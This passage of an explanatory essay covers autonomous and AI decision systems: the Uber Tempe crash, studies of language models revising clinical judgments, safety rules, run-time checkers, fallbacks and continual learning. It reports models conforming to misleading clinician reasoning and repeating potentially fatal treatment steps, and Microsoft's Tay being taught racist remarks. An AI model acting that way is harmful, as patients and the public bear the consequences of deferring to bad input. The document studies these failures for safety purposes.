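| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path by combining its past positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. A single position gives neither speed nor direction, so after most of the changes the software predicted that the pedestrian would stay where she was.

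The software had no good reason to discard those positions. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have moved about 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane, in the 2.6 seconds between the first lidar detection and the change to "bicycle". That movement was in the measurements whether the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. A truth maintenance system would have kept the positions, because they were based on laser readings and not on the class. Uber's software revised too readily, discarding beliefs that didn't depend on the one that had changed.

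Keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough. Even when her class stayed the same from one reading to the next, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It had no explicit goal to assign to someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict such a crossing from observed speed, but only for an object that it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

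Because of the wrong predictions, the car did not brake while it still had room to stop. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it needed about 42 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set on its braking. It still had about 50 metres when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres when the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact.

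### The second in which the car did not brake

The software now had roughly the right belief, that something was in the car's path and a collision was imminent, but it failed to brake immediately. Its design called for "action suppression", a one-second period in which it held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when that second began.

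When the second ended, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision. The design did not allow full braking just to soften an impact, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That danger is real, and designers have good reason to distrust software that keeps reclassifying the same object. But by adding the delay, Uber treated every emergency as a probable false alarm and left the response to a person who did not know there was an emergency.

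Volvo's emergency braking could have acted at about that point. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk. Volvo's system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 versions the car missed her, because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so real results might have been worse. Still, it suggests that even a belief formed so late could have saved her if the car had braked hard at once.

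### Sorting the faults

| Source of the fault | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Belief revision | The software dropped past positions when an object's class changed |
| Design | No explicit goal of crossing away from a crosswalk; a one-second delay; no hard braking to soften a crash; Volvo's emergency braking off |
| Staffing | One operator per car instead of two since autumn 2017, which let Uber run more cars |
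| Oversight | No dedicated safety manager; infrequent checks of the video of operators; too little supervision by Arizona's transportation department |

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and did not look up for 5 seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB also listed Uber's weak safety culture and the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross there as contributing factors.

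That ranking suits a test car with a human backup, but not a system that decides alone. With no operator to be distracted, the main causes would be the lost positions, the missing goal and the delay.

Uber later changed all three. The new software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point, and braked immediately in an emergency, even when braking could only soften the impact. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Because the simulation included all the changes, it can't show how much of the improvement came from better belief revision.

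### How much should a new fact change a diagnosis?

A language model that follows a patient through the night also has to revise its judgments. Script concordance tests already measure this skill in doctors. The doctor reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, learns one new fact, and rates how it changes their judgment, typically on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For the ward patient, the diagnosis might be infection, and the new fact might be that she started a new drug on Monday.

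Such questions often have no single right answer, so examiners compare each reply with those of a panel of experts. In the usual scoring, the panel's most popular answer gets a full mark, and any other answer gets part of a mark in proportion to how many experts chose it. If six of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2, then −1 gets 1 mark, 0 gets half a mark and −2 gets a sixth. Because of these partial marks, a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the answers were correct.

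Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten language models in a study that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the study, gives five of the scores:

| Model and release | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (April 2025) | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 63.9% |
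| OpenAI o1-preview (September 2024) | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (2025) | 52.1% |

The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but performed worse than senior residents and attending physicians.

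The models typically erred by revising too readily. They favoured the ends of the rating scale and often changed their assessment when a new fact should have made no difference. According to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025), they had particular trouble with irrelevant details, which they tried to explain when an experienced doctor would have ignored them. On a ward, where new readings arrive all day and most mean little, such a program would keep revising its assessment.

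The researchers suspected that training models to reason step by step makes this overconfidence worse. Their results give mixed support. In the February 2025 preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored highest of four models, ahead of the only reasoning model, o1-preview. The published version added o3, another reasoning model, which scored highest.

Large changes of mind can also be right. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models whose confidence moved further in either direction as they gathered information tended to gain more accuracy. The two findings are compatible because a model in an oral exam chooses what to ask and so receives more facts that should change its judgment, while a script concordance test deliberately includes facts that should not.

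In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) evaluated 61 models, including newer ones, on a suite of 30 medical benchmarks that included the test's public questions. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, all from late 2025, did best overall, but the overall ranking combines many kinds of task, so it can't show whether they had become better at this one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the test a deliberately constrained proxy, since choosing a number on a scale is much narrower than handling uncertainty in a written assessment. *ER-Reason* (2025) is a little closer to practice because it takes its cases from real emergency-room notes and adds new evidence in several steps, with three to five diagnoses to re-rate each time.

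### Clinging to an earlier estimate

A program that monitors a patient will usually have its last assessment among its inputs, and earlier work suggests it may revise that assessment poorly. On Belief-R, a 2024 test built on everyday reasoning puzzles, about 30 models generally struggled to withdraw a conclusion when new information undermined it, and the models that were good at this often withdrew conclusions they should have kept.

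Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested belief revision on the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. At six-hour intervals, a model estimated the chance that a patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours, once from the patient's current data alone and once with its previous assessment added. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from April 2025.

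Giving the model its previous assessment made its estimate less accurate 46% of the time and more accurate 30% of the time, with no change in the rest. The added history also raised the estimates by 9.5 percentage points on average, so part of the loss in accuracy may come from a general upward shift. Seven other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern to varying degrees. The pattern also appeared in a second group of patients, where the task was to predict whether they would need drugs to support their blood pressure.

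In natural records, sicker patients tend to have higher earlier estimates. To separate the two effects, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and replaced the model's earlier estimate with an invented one. When they raised the invented estimate from 10% to 90%, the model's new estimate rose by 26 points.

An earlier estimate can reasonably influence a later one. Bayes' theorem starts from a prior probability, and if 10% and 90% had come from separate, reliable knowledge, the same new evidence should usually leave the two answers far apart. Here they contained no such knowledge. The model's genuine estimates had no independent source either, since they rested on measurements that the summary of the last 24 hours already covered. Using its earlier conclusion alongside that summary was therefore a form of double counting. Simply repeating a measurement, by contrast, left the model's estimate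 unchanged 97% of the time.

An error of that size can change who decides. If a ward program's estimates shifted as much, it could put the same patient's chance of infection at 50% after a low earlier estimate and at 76% after a high one. The referral rule described earlier would call a doctor at 50% but start treatment without one at 76%.

Zeng and Zhang also changed the patient's breathing data while keeping the earlier estimate fixed. The model nearly always moved its estimate in the right direction, but strongly worse readings raised it by 45 points, while equally strong improvements lowered it by only 26. An estimate of 30% has more room to rise than to fall, which explains some of the gap. After the researchers adjusted for this, the model still reacted more to moderate or strong worsening than to equivalent improvement, though it reacted slightly less to subtle worsening.

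A decision rule that treats a missed infection as ten times as bad as needless treatment is already cautious. If the program also overestimates the probability of infection because it gives extra weight to bad news as a precaution, it counts the same caution twice, and recovering patients stay on drugs they no longer need.

Warning the model in the prompt that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date did not help. The warning slightly reduced the earlier figure's influence on the new one, but the share of estimates that were worse than with no history rose by about 4 points. A stricter method used the history only when measurements such as oxygen levels had clearly moved in the same direction as the change the history made to the estimate. This improved the balance of good and bad revisions, but the method used the history only 5.6% of the time, and average accuracy was no better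 than without it. For this model, the best policy was to leave out the old estimate and start again from the data.

The main weakness of the study is that the model was a very poor forecaster. Given one patient who would need a ventilator and one who would not, it assigned the higher risk to the correct patient about 54.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model with so little skill may rely on an earlier number because it can extract little from the other information. Larger versions did not reliably do better, but none of the eight models was close to the leading models of late 2026, so the effect still has to be measured in those.

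A model that keeps its early assessments is also likely to be keeping its worst ones, because it made them with the least information. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, on a study of 21 models, reports that the models are improving at diagnosis when they have full information but are still weak at listing the possible diagnoses when information is scarce.

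### Giving way to a doctor

Other people's opinions can mislead a model, just as its own can. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 difficult published cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first worked from the case alone, then received it with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one version, the clinician's list of diagnoses included the right one. In the other, the list omitted it and the clinician recommended plausible but harmful next steps.

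| Model and release | Change in how often it listed the right diagnosis, after misleading reasoning | Share of potentially fatal steps it repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | −29.8 points | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | −17.2 points | 78% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning (August 2025) | −1.7 to −4.4 points, depending on the setting | 26% at the highest setting |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning (November 2025) | +0.2 points | 11% |

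The newer models were much better at keeping their diagnoses, and reasoning helped GPT-5, whose drop was 10.4 points without it. But a model that resisted a bad diagnosis could still accept a bad plan, and repeating 11% of the potentially fatal steps is still alarming in a system that would carry them out.

Making the model ignore doctors wouldn't solve this. Good reasoning from a clinician raised the share of cases in which the model listed the right diagnosis by 20.4 points on average, while misleading reasoning lowered it by 5.4 points. On those averages, listening to the clinician raises the share overall if the clinician's list contains the right diagnosis more than about one time in five. However, the gain is partly copying, because the right answer was on the list, and this calculation leaves out the harmful steps. The model needs some idea of how far to trust the clinician. Lopez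 and colleagues tried telling three newer models that the clinician was unsure, and all three recovered accuracy without losing the benefit of good advice.

When the researchers had a clinician argue with the models over several turns, the models ranged from highly conformist to dogmatic. A conformist model gives up a correct diagnosis under pressure, and a dogmatic one keeps a wrong diagnosis when the doctor has good reasons to change it. The problem would remain without the doctor, because hospital records contain many earlier diagnoses and plans, some of them mistaken, and an unsupervised program would read those in much the same way as it reads a clinician's message.

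Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* describes a widely discussed study in which o1-preview outperformed physicians on some common clinical reasoning tasks, although the results do not suggest that such systems are ready to practise. A model can outperform doctors at diagnosing from a given set of facts and still be worse than they are at revising the diagnosis when a single new fact arrives.

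### Are these beliefs at all?

The word "belief" applies to Uber's software in Rakow's sense, because the software assigned the woman a class, a position and a predicted path, and used them to steer.

It is less clear whether a language model's answer counts as a belief. Zeng and Zhang use "belief" only for the risk estimate that the model writes down, and they warn against reading a human habit of mind into the results. A sceptic could go further and say that the model in their experiment had nothing to revise, because it produced each estimate afresh from its input text and its previous estimate was just part of that text.

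The sceptic may be right, and that affects how the problem can be fixed. Uber's engineers could find the rule that discarded positions and rewrite it. No one can point to such a rule in Qwen3-8B, but whoever builds the program around it decides whether to include the old estimate in the prompt.

If a program gives a drug without review whenever a model's estimate exceeds 70%, and the estimate moves from 50% to 76%, the patient gets the drug whether or not the model believes the new figure. Whether it believes the figure does matter for testing, because Yamin and colleagues found that models act partly on information missing from their stated probabilities. A stated estimate could therefore stay the same while the action changed, or the reverse. Neither the script concordance study nor the intensive-care study had the model act on its answer. A test for an unsupervised system should record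 both the estimate and the action.

### What leaves a record

Zeng and Zhang could show that the invented estimate caused the shift because their experiment changed one thing at a time and counted the results over thousands of cases. No patient's treatment depended on the answer, so the experiment can't show how much harm would follow. In the Tempe crash, a specific rule in working software did lead to harm, but one crash isn't enough to estimate how often that happens. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and between September 2016 and the crash the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, most of which involved another vehicle hitting the test car. The software may have lost track of people's movements on many of the drives along that route without anyone being hurt.

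Public accounts of how a deployed system's beliefs changed from moment to moment, like the one from Tempe, are rare. That one exists because the car kept detailed logs, Uber gave investigators a playback of them, and a public agency had the authority and staff to publish its findings, including a separate *Vehicle Automation Report* on the software. The Cruise timeline became public after the company commissioned its own investigation. Both accounts followed collisions that nobody could overlook. If a hospital program kept a wrong estimate overnight and the patient got sicker, perhaps nobody would think to check the log, because patients on wards get sicker for many other reasons.

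## How can a system that decides alone be kept within safe limits?

If nobody is likely to check a ward program's log, its limits have to work before it acts. Designers can write rules about what it must and must not do, search in advance for decisions that could cause harm, and add a separate component that blocks unsafe actions during use. All of this becomes harder if the program keeps learning after release.

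### Rules about harm

In *Automating assistance for safety critical decisions* (1990), a year before his paper with Krause, John Fox wanted decision procedures to be theoretically sound, flexible in unpredictable settings, and accountable to human supervisors and auditors. Flexibility and accountability conflict, because a program that can handle a patient nobody foresaw may also make a decision nobody has considered. Without a supervisor, the program can still store its arguments for an auditor, but the auditor will read them only after the patient has had the drug.

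His laboratory then joined RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions), a three-year, £1.3 million project with UK government funding. According to Tech Monitor, the laboratory was to build a program for managing cancer patients, while Lloyd's Register worked on one for assessing the safety of ships and nuclear power stations. A law firm studied who would be liable if such systems went wrong. Researchers at Queen Mary and Westfield College looked for ways to represent general ideas such as "fail-safe" in a form a program could reason with.

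Cancer treatment was a demanding test. The dose that works best against a tumour is often close to one that threatens the patient's life, and a clinic might follow as many as 40 treatment plans of 30 to 50 pages each. Hammond, Harris and colleagues, in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (1994), went through many such plans and drew general safety rules from them. In plain words, one rule is that a program should not perform action A during action B if:

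- B is a necessary part of the treatment plan
- B has an effect that could be hazardous
- A makes that effect worse or more likely
- there is an alternative to A that does not have this effect

Suppose the ward patient is receiving cisplatin, a cancer drug that can damage the kidneys, and the program picks gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage them too. If another antibiotic would work, all four conditions hold, and the program must reject gentamicin. Someone has to record what each drug does to the kidneys, but does not have to write a separate warning for every pair of drugs.

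Because of its last condition, the rule does not apply when the patient's bacteria resist every other antibiotic, so it cannot guide the program in the hardest version of the decision. Deleting the condition would be worse, because the program would then have to refuse the only drug that might save her.

Hammond and colleagues first used these rules to check changes that doctors made to the computer's recommendations. This version could not represent the order of events, or the difference between what a doctor may do and what a doctor must do. They therefore tried a logic that separately marks actions as safe, authorised, recommended, preferred or obligatory. These distinctions matter more when no doctor is involved. A first dose of penicillin may be safe for the patient although the program has no authority to give it, and taking a blood culture beforehand may be obligatory. A program that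 could only label actions "allowed" could not represent these differences.

Fox and Subrata Das, who had worked on this logic, developed the approach in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000). *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001) describes it as combining knowledge-based systems and software engineering with methods from logic programming and planning. A European project listed by CORDIS, the EU's research database, planned to combine the domino model with "safety axioms", general rules meant to deal with hazards that nobody could foresee individually. The kidney rule illustrates how this might work. It would cover a future drug once somebody entered its effects, but it would miss any undiscovered effect.

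### Decision Safety Analysis

Software can meet its requirements and still be unsafe if those requirements overlook a hazard. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, point out that a program built to high standards and working as intended can still give bad advice, for example to a patient with an unusual combination of conditions. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, no modern aircraft accident has happened because engineers failed to verify that software met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to requirements that did not address the hazards. In their example, the Boeing 737 MAX, the designers had not addressed the danger of one faulty sensor.

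Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, offer a method for finding such requirements, which they call Decision Safety Analysis. They developed it on small robots that deliver packages in a university building and sometimes approach a blind corner. The analysis has five steps:

1. List the features of the surroundings that bear on the decision, such as a blind corner or an object in the robot's path.
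2. Find each point at which the robot must decide, and list its options. The robot controls only its speed and direction, so it can carry on, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait.
3. Combine each option with what is true and what the robot believes. There may or may not be a blind corner, and the robot may or may not believe there is one, which gives four cases for every option.
4. Work out what would happen in each case.
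5. For each hazardous case, change the design or write a safety requirement.

A robot that fails to detect a blind corner creates a hazard if it continues past at full speed. If it takes another route, it is safe only by luck, because it still hasn't detected the corner. Stopping suddenly for a corner that isn't there can also be unsafe. The robot must therefore slow to 0.25 metres a second near a blind corner. The building's control system must enforce lower speeds at permanent corners, while the robot must detect temporary ones itself, such as where a bag against a desk blocks its view.

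The third step suits a system without an analyst because it treats a false belief as an ordinary case to plan for. For the ward patient, with infection as the only feature and three options, the analysis gives twelve cases:

| Truth | Program's belief | Treat now | Test first | Hold off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | Infected | Correct | Short delay | Hazardous: infection goes untreated |
| Infected | Not infected | Right treatment, by luck | Test may reveal the mistake | Hazardous: infection goes untreated |
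| Not infected | Infected | Side effects, and the real cause may go unnoticed | Test will usually reveal the mistake | Safe, by luck |
| Not infected | Not infected | Needless drug | Needless discomfort | Correct |

Osborne and colleagues describe each hazardous scenario in a standard form that states the task, the relevant state of the world and the decision. In this case, one scenario would be "the program is deciding on treatment, the patient is infected, and the program holds off". The next step is to find out how the program could make that decision.

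For this they use a targeted version of HAZOP (hazard and operability study), an established technique in which engineers apply guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than" to each part of a process. Applied to "the patient's blood result", these give a missing result, a late result and a result from another patient. The last is the swapped wristband, which the ward program could not detect. An analyst who thought of it could require the program to compare the patient's blood group with an older record before relying on a negative test, since scanning the same wristband again would repeat the mistake.

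Applied to the robots, the method produced 32 safety requirements, three of them for the building's control system. The team also did a full HAZOP of the whole delivery task, which ran to 834 lines and yielded no additional requirements for the robots. This suggests that the shorter analysis saved a lot of work without missing much.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because the same team carried out both analyses using the same diagrams of the robots' decisions. Both would have missed any danger the diagrams left out. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a complete description of the surroundings. They tried it on only one robot system, in a building where they could control conditions, and do not claim that it would work as well elsewhere. They also did not measure whether the requirements prevented accidents.

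The number of cases may be a problem on a ward, because each true-or-false feature multiplies it by four. With three options, four features give 768 cases and eight give almost 200,000. Analysts would have to decide which features to leave out before they knew which ones mattered.

### A simple checker for a complex system

A second safeguard, called a run-time monitor or guard, works while the system is running. It requires the complex system that proposes actions, a simple checker, a fallback action, and a rule for switching to the fallback. Fox and Thomson proposed similar "guardian" functions for medicine, which would intervene when a decision looked inappropriate or when nobody had acted on a hazard.

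Engineers like to pair a complex system with a short checker because they can't test the complex system enough. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a catastrophic failure in an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50%. Supporting the airliner target by testing alone would take roughly a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Engineers therefore also need to understand why a system works, which they can do for a short checker but not for a neural network with millions of learned settings.

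A drone that must stay inside a fixed area is a good case for a checker, because conventional navigation equipment can determine where it is. The hard part is the switching rule. The drone must begin to brake when its distance from the boundary falls to

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + possible error in position

Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the checker and brakes take 1.5 seconds to respond, braking slows the drone by 4 metres per second each second, and its measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. The checker must then trigger the brakes 30 + 50 + 5 = 85 metres before the boundary. If it waited until the drone crossed the boundary, it would detect the violation too late to prevent it. If a tailwind halves the braking, the distance rises to 135 metres, so a checker designed for calm air would brake too late even if it were programmed perfectly.

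On the ward, a checker could block any antibiotic on the patient's allergy list, any dose above a set maximum, and gentamicin during cisplatin. Programmers could test these checks thoroughly in an afternoon. The checker would not assess whether the patient needs an antibiotic at all, so it would miss most of the program's possible mistakes.

### When the checker shares the mistake

The central difficulty Bloomfield and Rushby identify is that a checker needs accurate information about what is happening. A self-driving car uses learned software to turn camera images and laser readings into a model of the road, and plans its movements from that model. Conventional software can reliably check that a planned movement will not hit anything in the model. But if a pedestrian is missing from the model, the checker will approve a movement that would hit her.

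They compare several ways to arrange the parts. "Assured" here means that engineers have strong, documented reasons to expect the arrangement to be safe.

| Arrangement | If the main system fails to see a pedestrian | Assured? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | The car drives on | No |
| Checker that uses the same model of the road | The checker approves | No |
| Checker with its own learned model | The checker may stop the car, but its own model could also be wrong | No |
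| Two different perception systems that build one model, plus a checker | The car may stop if the second system sees her | Weakly |
| Conventional backup with simple sensors of its own | The backup brakes if it detects an obstacle | Yes, for the hazards it covers |

The qualification in the last row is large. Uber's test car in Tempe had such a backup, Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off. But Bloomfield and Rushby report that current emergency braking does nothing in tests of sideways collisions at junctions. A simple radar also can't distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block, so a car that relied on it might brake hard for both.

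Using two learned systems helps less than their separate error rates suggest, because both may fail in the same situations. Suppose each misses a pedestrian in one encounter out of 10,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. Now suppose that all the mistakes happen in the one encounter in 1,000 where the pedestrian is hard to see, and that each system independently misses 10% of those pedestrians. Each still misses one in 10,000 overall, but both fail together once in 100,000 encounters, a thousand times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate that such failures are independent, and no strong reason to believe they are. They doubt that the training data for any car included a pedestrian thrown under its wheels, as happened in the Cruise crash.

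One way to keep a system that decides alone within safe limits is to combine several imperfect layers of protection. Nuclear plants commonly have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that brings the plant back when it strays from normal conditions, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a much higher standard. The limitation system doesn't have to be perfect, because its job is to make emergency shutdowns rare. A car could similarly use a second learned system to avoid most trouble early and gently, with crude but dependable emergency braking as a backup.

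They also suggest giving a car several backups, each designed for narrow conditions. Radar and hard braking may suit city traffic, while on a motorway the car needs longer-range sensors and has to slow down earlier. Another component would have to recognise the conditions and select the backup. They expect this to be fairly simple, though the car's safety would then depend on that classification too.

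The system could also predict what its sensors should report next, and reassess the situation when the readings differ greatly from the prediction. If a vehicle ahead vanishes, the system might infer that something unseen is hiding it, and slow down. This would have helped with some of the failures of belief revision described earlier, but it doesn't help with a consistent blind spot. A system that can't detect white trucks against clouds will predict an empty road, detect an empty road and find no mismatch.

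Often the most dependable way to keep such a system safe is to make its task easier. An autonomous shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need to recognise cyclists. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about London's Docklands Light Railway, which has run without drivers for decades with a good safety record, because barriers keep people off the tracks and signals keep trains apart. Hospitals have fewer ways to simplify the task. A ward can't exclude patients with confusing symptoms, but it could let a program decide only about adults with working kidneys and no allergies.

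In medicine, the model shared by the program and its checker is usually the patient's record. If a clerk failed to enter a penicillin allergy, the program will propose penicillin and the checker will find nothing wrong. The pharmacy's separate history might show the allergy, unless the pharmacy copied its list from the hospital.

### Which fallback, when doing nothing is dangerous?

When the checker blocks an action, something else must take its place. In aviation, this has usually meant giving control to a pilot. In a 2018 report for NASA, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues explain that safety assurance relies on this transfer, and that more autonomous aircraft will need automation to deal with the danger instead. McDermid and colleagues ask developers to plan for cases where a system is outside the conditions it was designed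 for and handing control to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

| Setting | Obvious fallback | Why it may not be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Stop and wait | Someone close behind may fall over it |
| Self-driving car | Stop in the lane or pull over | Another car may hit it, or there may be a person underneath |
| Aircraft | Land at the nearest suitable airport | The flight there takes time, and the runway may be blocked |
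| Nuclear reactor | Shut down | The fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards |
| Ward patient | Start no new treatment | An infection may kill her |

A driverless Cruise taxi dragged a woman along the road while carrying out the response planned for minor collisions. A fallback like this is also a decision, so it can be based on the same errors about the situation as the action it replaces.

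Choosing the fallback whose worst outcome is least bad can go wrong when a system applies it widely. Suppose the ward program loses its link to the laboratory and no longer has reliable probabilities for any patient. On the earlier figures, holding off could forgo 10 units for a patient, while treating could lose at most 1, so treating looks like the cautious choice. But if only 2% of patients are infected, treating all 1,000 in the hospital would lose an average of 0.78 units per patient, or 780 units in total.

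A better fallback would continue the treatments already under way, alert the staff, and start antibiotics only for patients whose bedside readings are alarming on their own. If 50 patients have such readings and 10 of them are infected, treating all 50 gains 10 × 10 − 40 × 1 = 60 units. This fallback is a second, simpler decision program with its own threshold and errors, so engineers need to test it as carefully as the first. That may be difficult because it will run rarely, and only when something else has already failed.

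The fallback also has to suit the system's current condition. A drone with a full battery can return to its base, but one with two minutes of power left has to land where it is. A checker that blocks actions without confirming that a safe alternative exists may leave the system with no safe action.

### Should a system go on learning?

Learning after deployment changes how a program assesses every later patient, whereas revising a belief changes its assessment of only one. Sometimes developers make this change by collecting new data, retraining the program and releasing a new version. A program can also adjust itself during use without anyone reviewing the change first, and an unsupervised system has no more far-reaching way to revise itself.

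The case for freezing a system starts with the evidence for its safety. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers who are already 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults can use a period of operation without failure to justify confidence in about ten times that period. This makes testing practicable. An airliner system might need 10,000 hours of tests to support its first 100,000 hours in service, and the experience of those hours would support the next stage. But the argument assumes that the system in service is the one that engineers tested. If a program rewrites itself every night, yesterday's record is weaker evidence about tomorrow's decisions. (Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that learned components qualify for this calculation at all, since nobody understands them well enough to justify the initial 95%.)

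A learning system may also learn the wrong thing. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to improve by talking to people on Twitter. Within a day, malicious users had taught it to make racist remarks, and the company shut it down. A ward program could learn the wrong thing without any malice. Suppose it gives antibiotics early to a certain type of patient, and the drugs stop bacteria from growing in later cultures. If it learned from those cultures, it would underestimate how often such patients are infected and stop treating them.

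A frozen system can still become dangerous if its patients change. On the earlier figures, treating everyone whose infection alarm went off gained 62 units per 1,000 patients. Suppose a winter virus gives many uninfected patients a fast pulse, and the rate of false alarms doubles from 10% to 20%. The hospital still gets 16 true alarms per 1,000 patients but now has 196 false ones, so only 7.5% of alarms are true. That is below the 9% threshold for treatment, so the same policy now loses 36 units.

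In April 2020, staff at the University of Michigan's hospital noticed that COVID-19 had changed the patients it was admitting, and they turned off its sepsis model. Medical knowledge also changes. Fox and Thomson note that research often finds past practices to be ineffective or even hazardous, so a program that keeps following the guidance from its release date may end up recommending such practices.

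### What the rules allow

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly), favors keeping a system fixed once it is in use. It sorts safety functions into four levels by how reliable they must be. At all but the lowest level, its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, is meant for use alongside that standard. It says that the methods conventional standards recommend don't fully match the way developers build AI, and that developers will have to fill the gap with alternative safety arguments. It also calls for strict control over changes to data and algorithms as well as to ordinary software.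 *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, an international technical report from the same year, distinguishes three categories of AI: AI that engineers can assess under existing standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known.

EASA's 2024 guidance for aviation covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze before approval. It leaves out systems that learn in flight.

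The FDA has gone furthest towards a compromise. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device and, if the FDA authorises it, later make the listed changes without a new application. Under the agency's guidance, reissued in August 2025, a plan consists of a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes may be automatic and may differ between hospitals, but the device must stay within its intended use.

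For the infection alarm, a plan might let the hospital adjust the threshold every three months. With the new threshold, the alarm would have to catch at least 80% of infections among recent patients whose records were not used in the adjustment. Otherwise, the hospital would restore the old threshold. The plan could not let the program start deciding about children on the basis of a few cases.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the maker specified in advance, and that the original assessment covered, do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

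These plans work well for gradual, expected change. A hospital most needs to update its program when a new disease appears, but the plans help less then because the necessary change may not be on the list. A three-month cycle would also have been far too slow in the spring of 2020. In such cases, the plan's best safeguard may be a rule for when the program must stop deciding.

Another option is to let the complex system keep learning while its checker stays fixed. The argument for the checker's safety doesn't depend on how the complex system works, so it still holds when that system changes. This is reasonable for a drone inside a fixed boundary. On a hospital ward, a checker can cover only some of the dangers, and learning could shift the system's mistakes toward those the checker doesn't catch. For example, if the checker enforces a maximum dose of 500 milligrams and the system learns from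 a misleading measure of success that more is better, it may settle on 499 milligrams for every patient.

### What engineers still cannot demonstrate

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that companies already use machine learning in some physical systems, but finds that extending the rigorous practices of safety engineering to machine learning components "brings significant challenges". No single authority can settle these challenges because, according to the report, each sector has its own standards, regulators and ways of establishing confidence.

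A year earlier, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that methods that can guarantee a stable answer when an image changes slightly worked only for fairly simple systems, not for the software that detects objects for a self-driving car. They added that even such a guarantee would not be enough, because a stable answer can still be wrong. Better ways of combining sensors had replaced the one in Uber's test car, they wrote, but nobody knew how to provide assurance for them.

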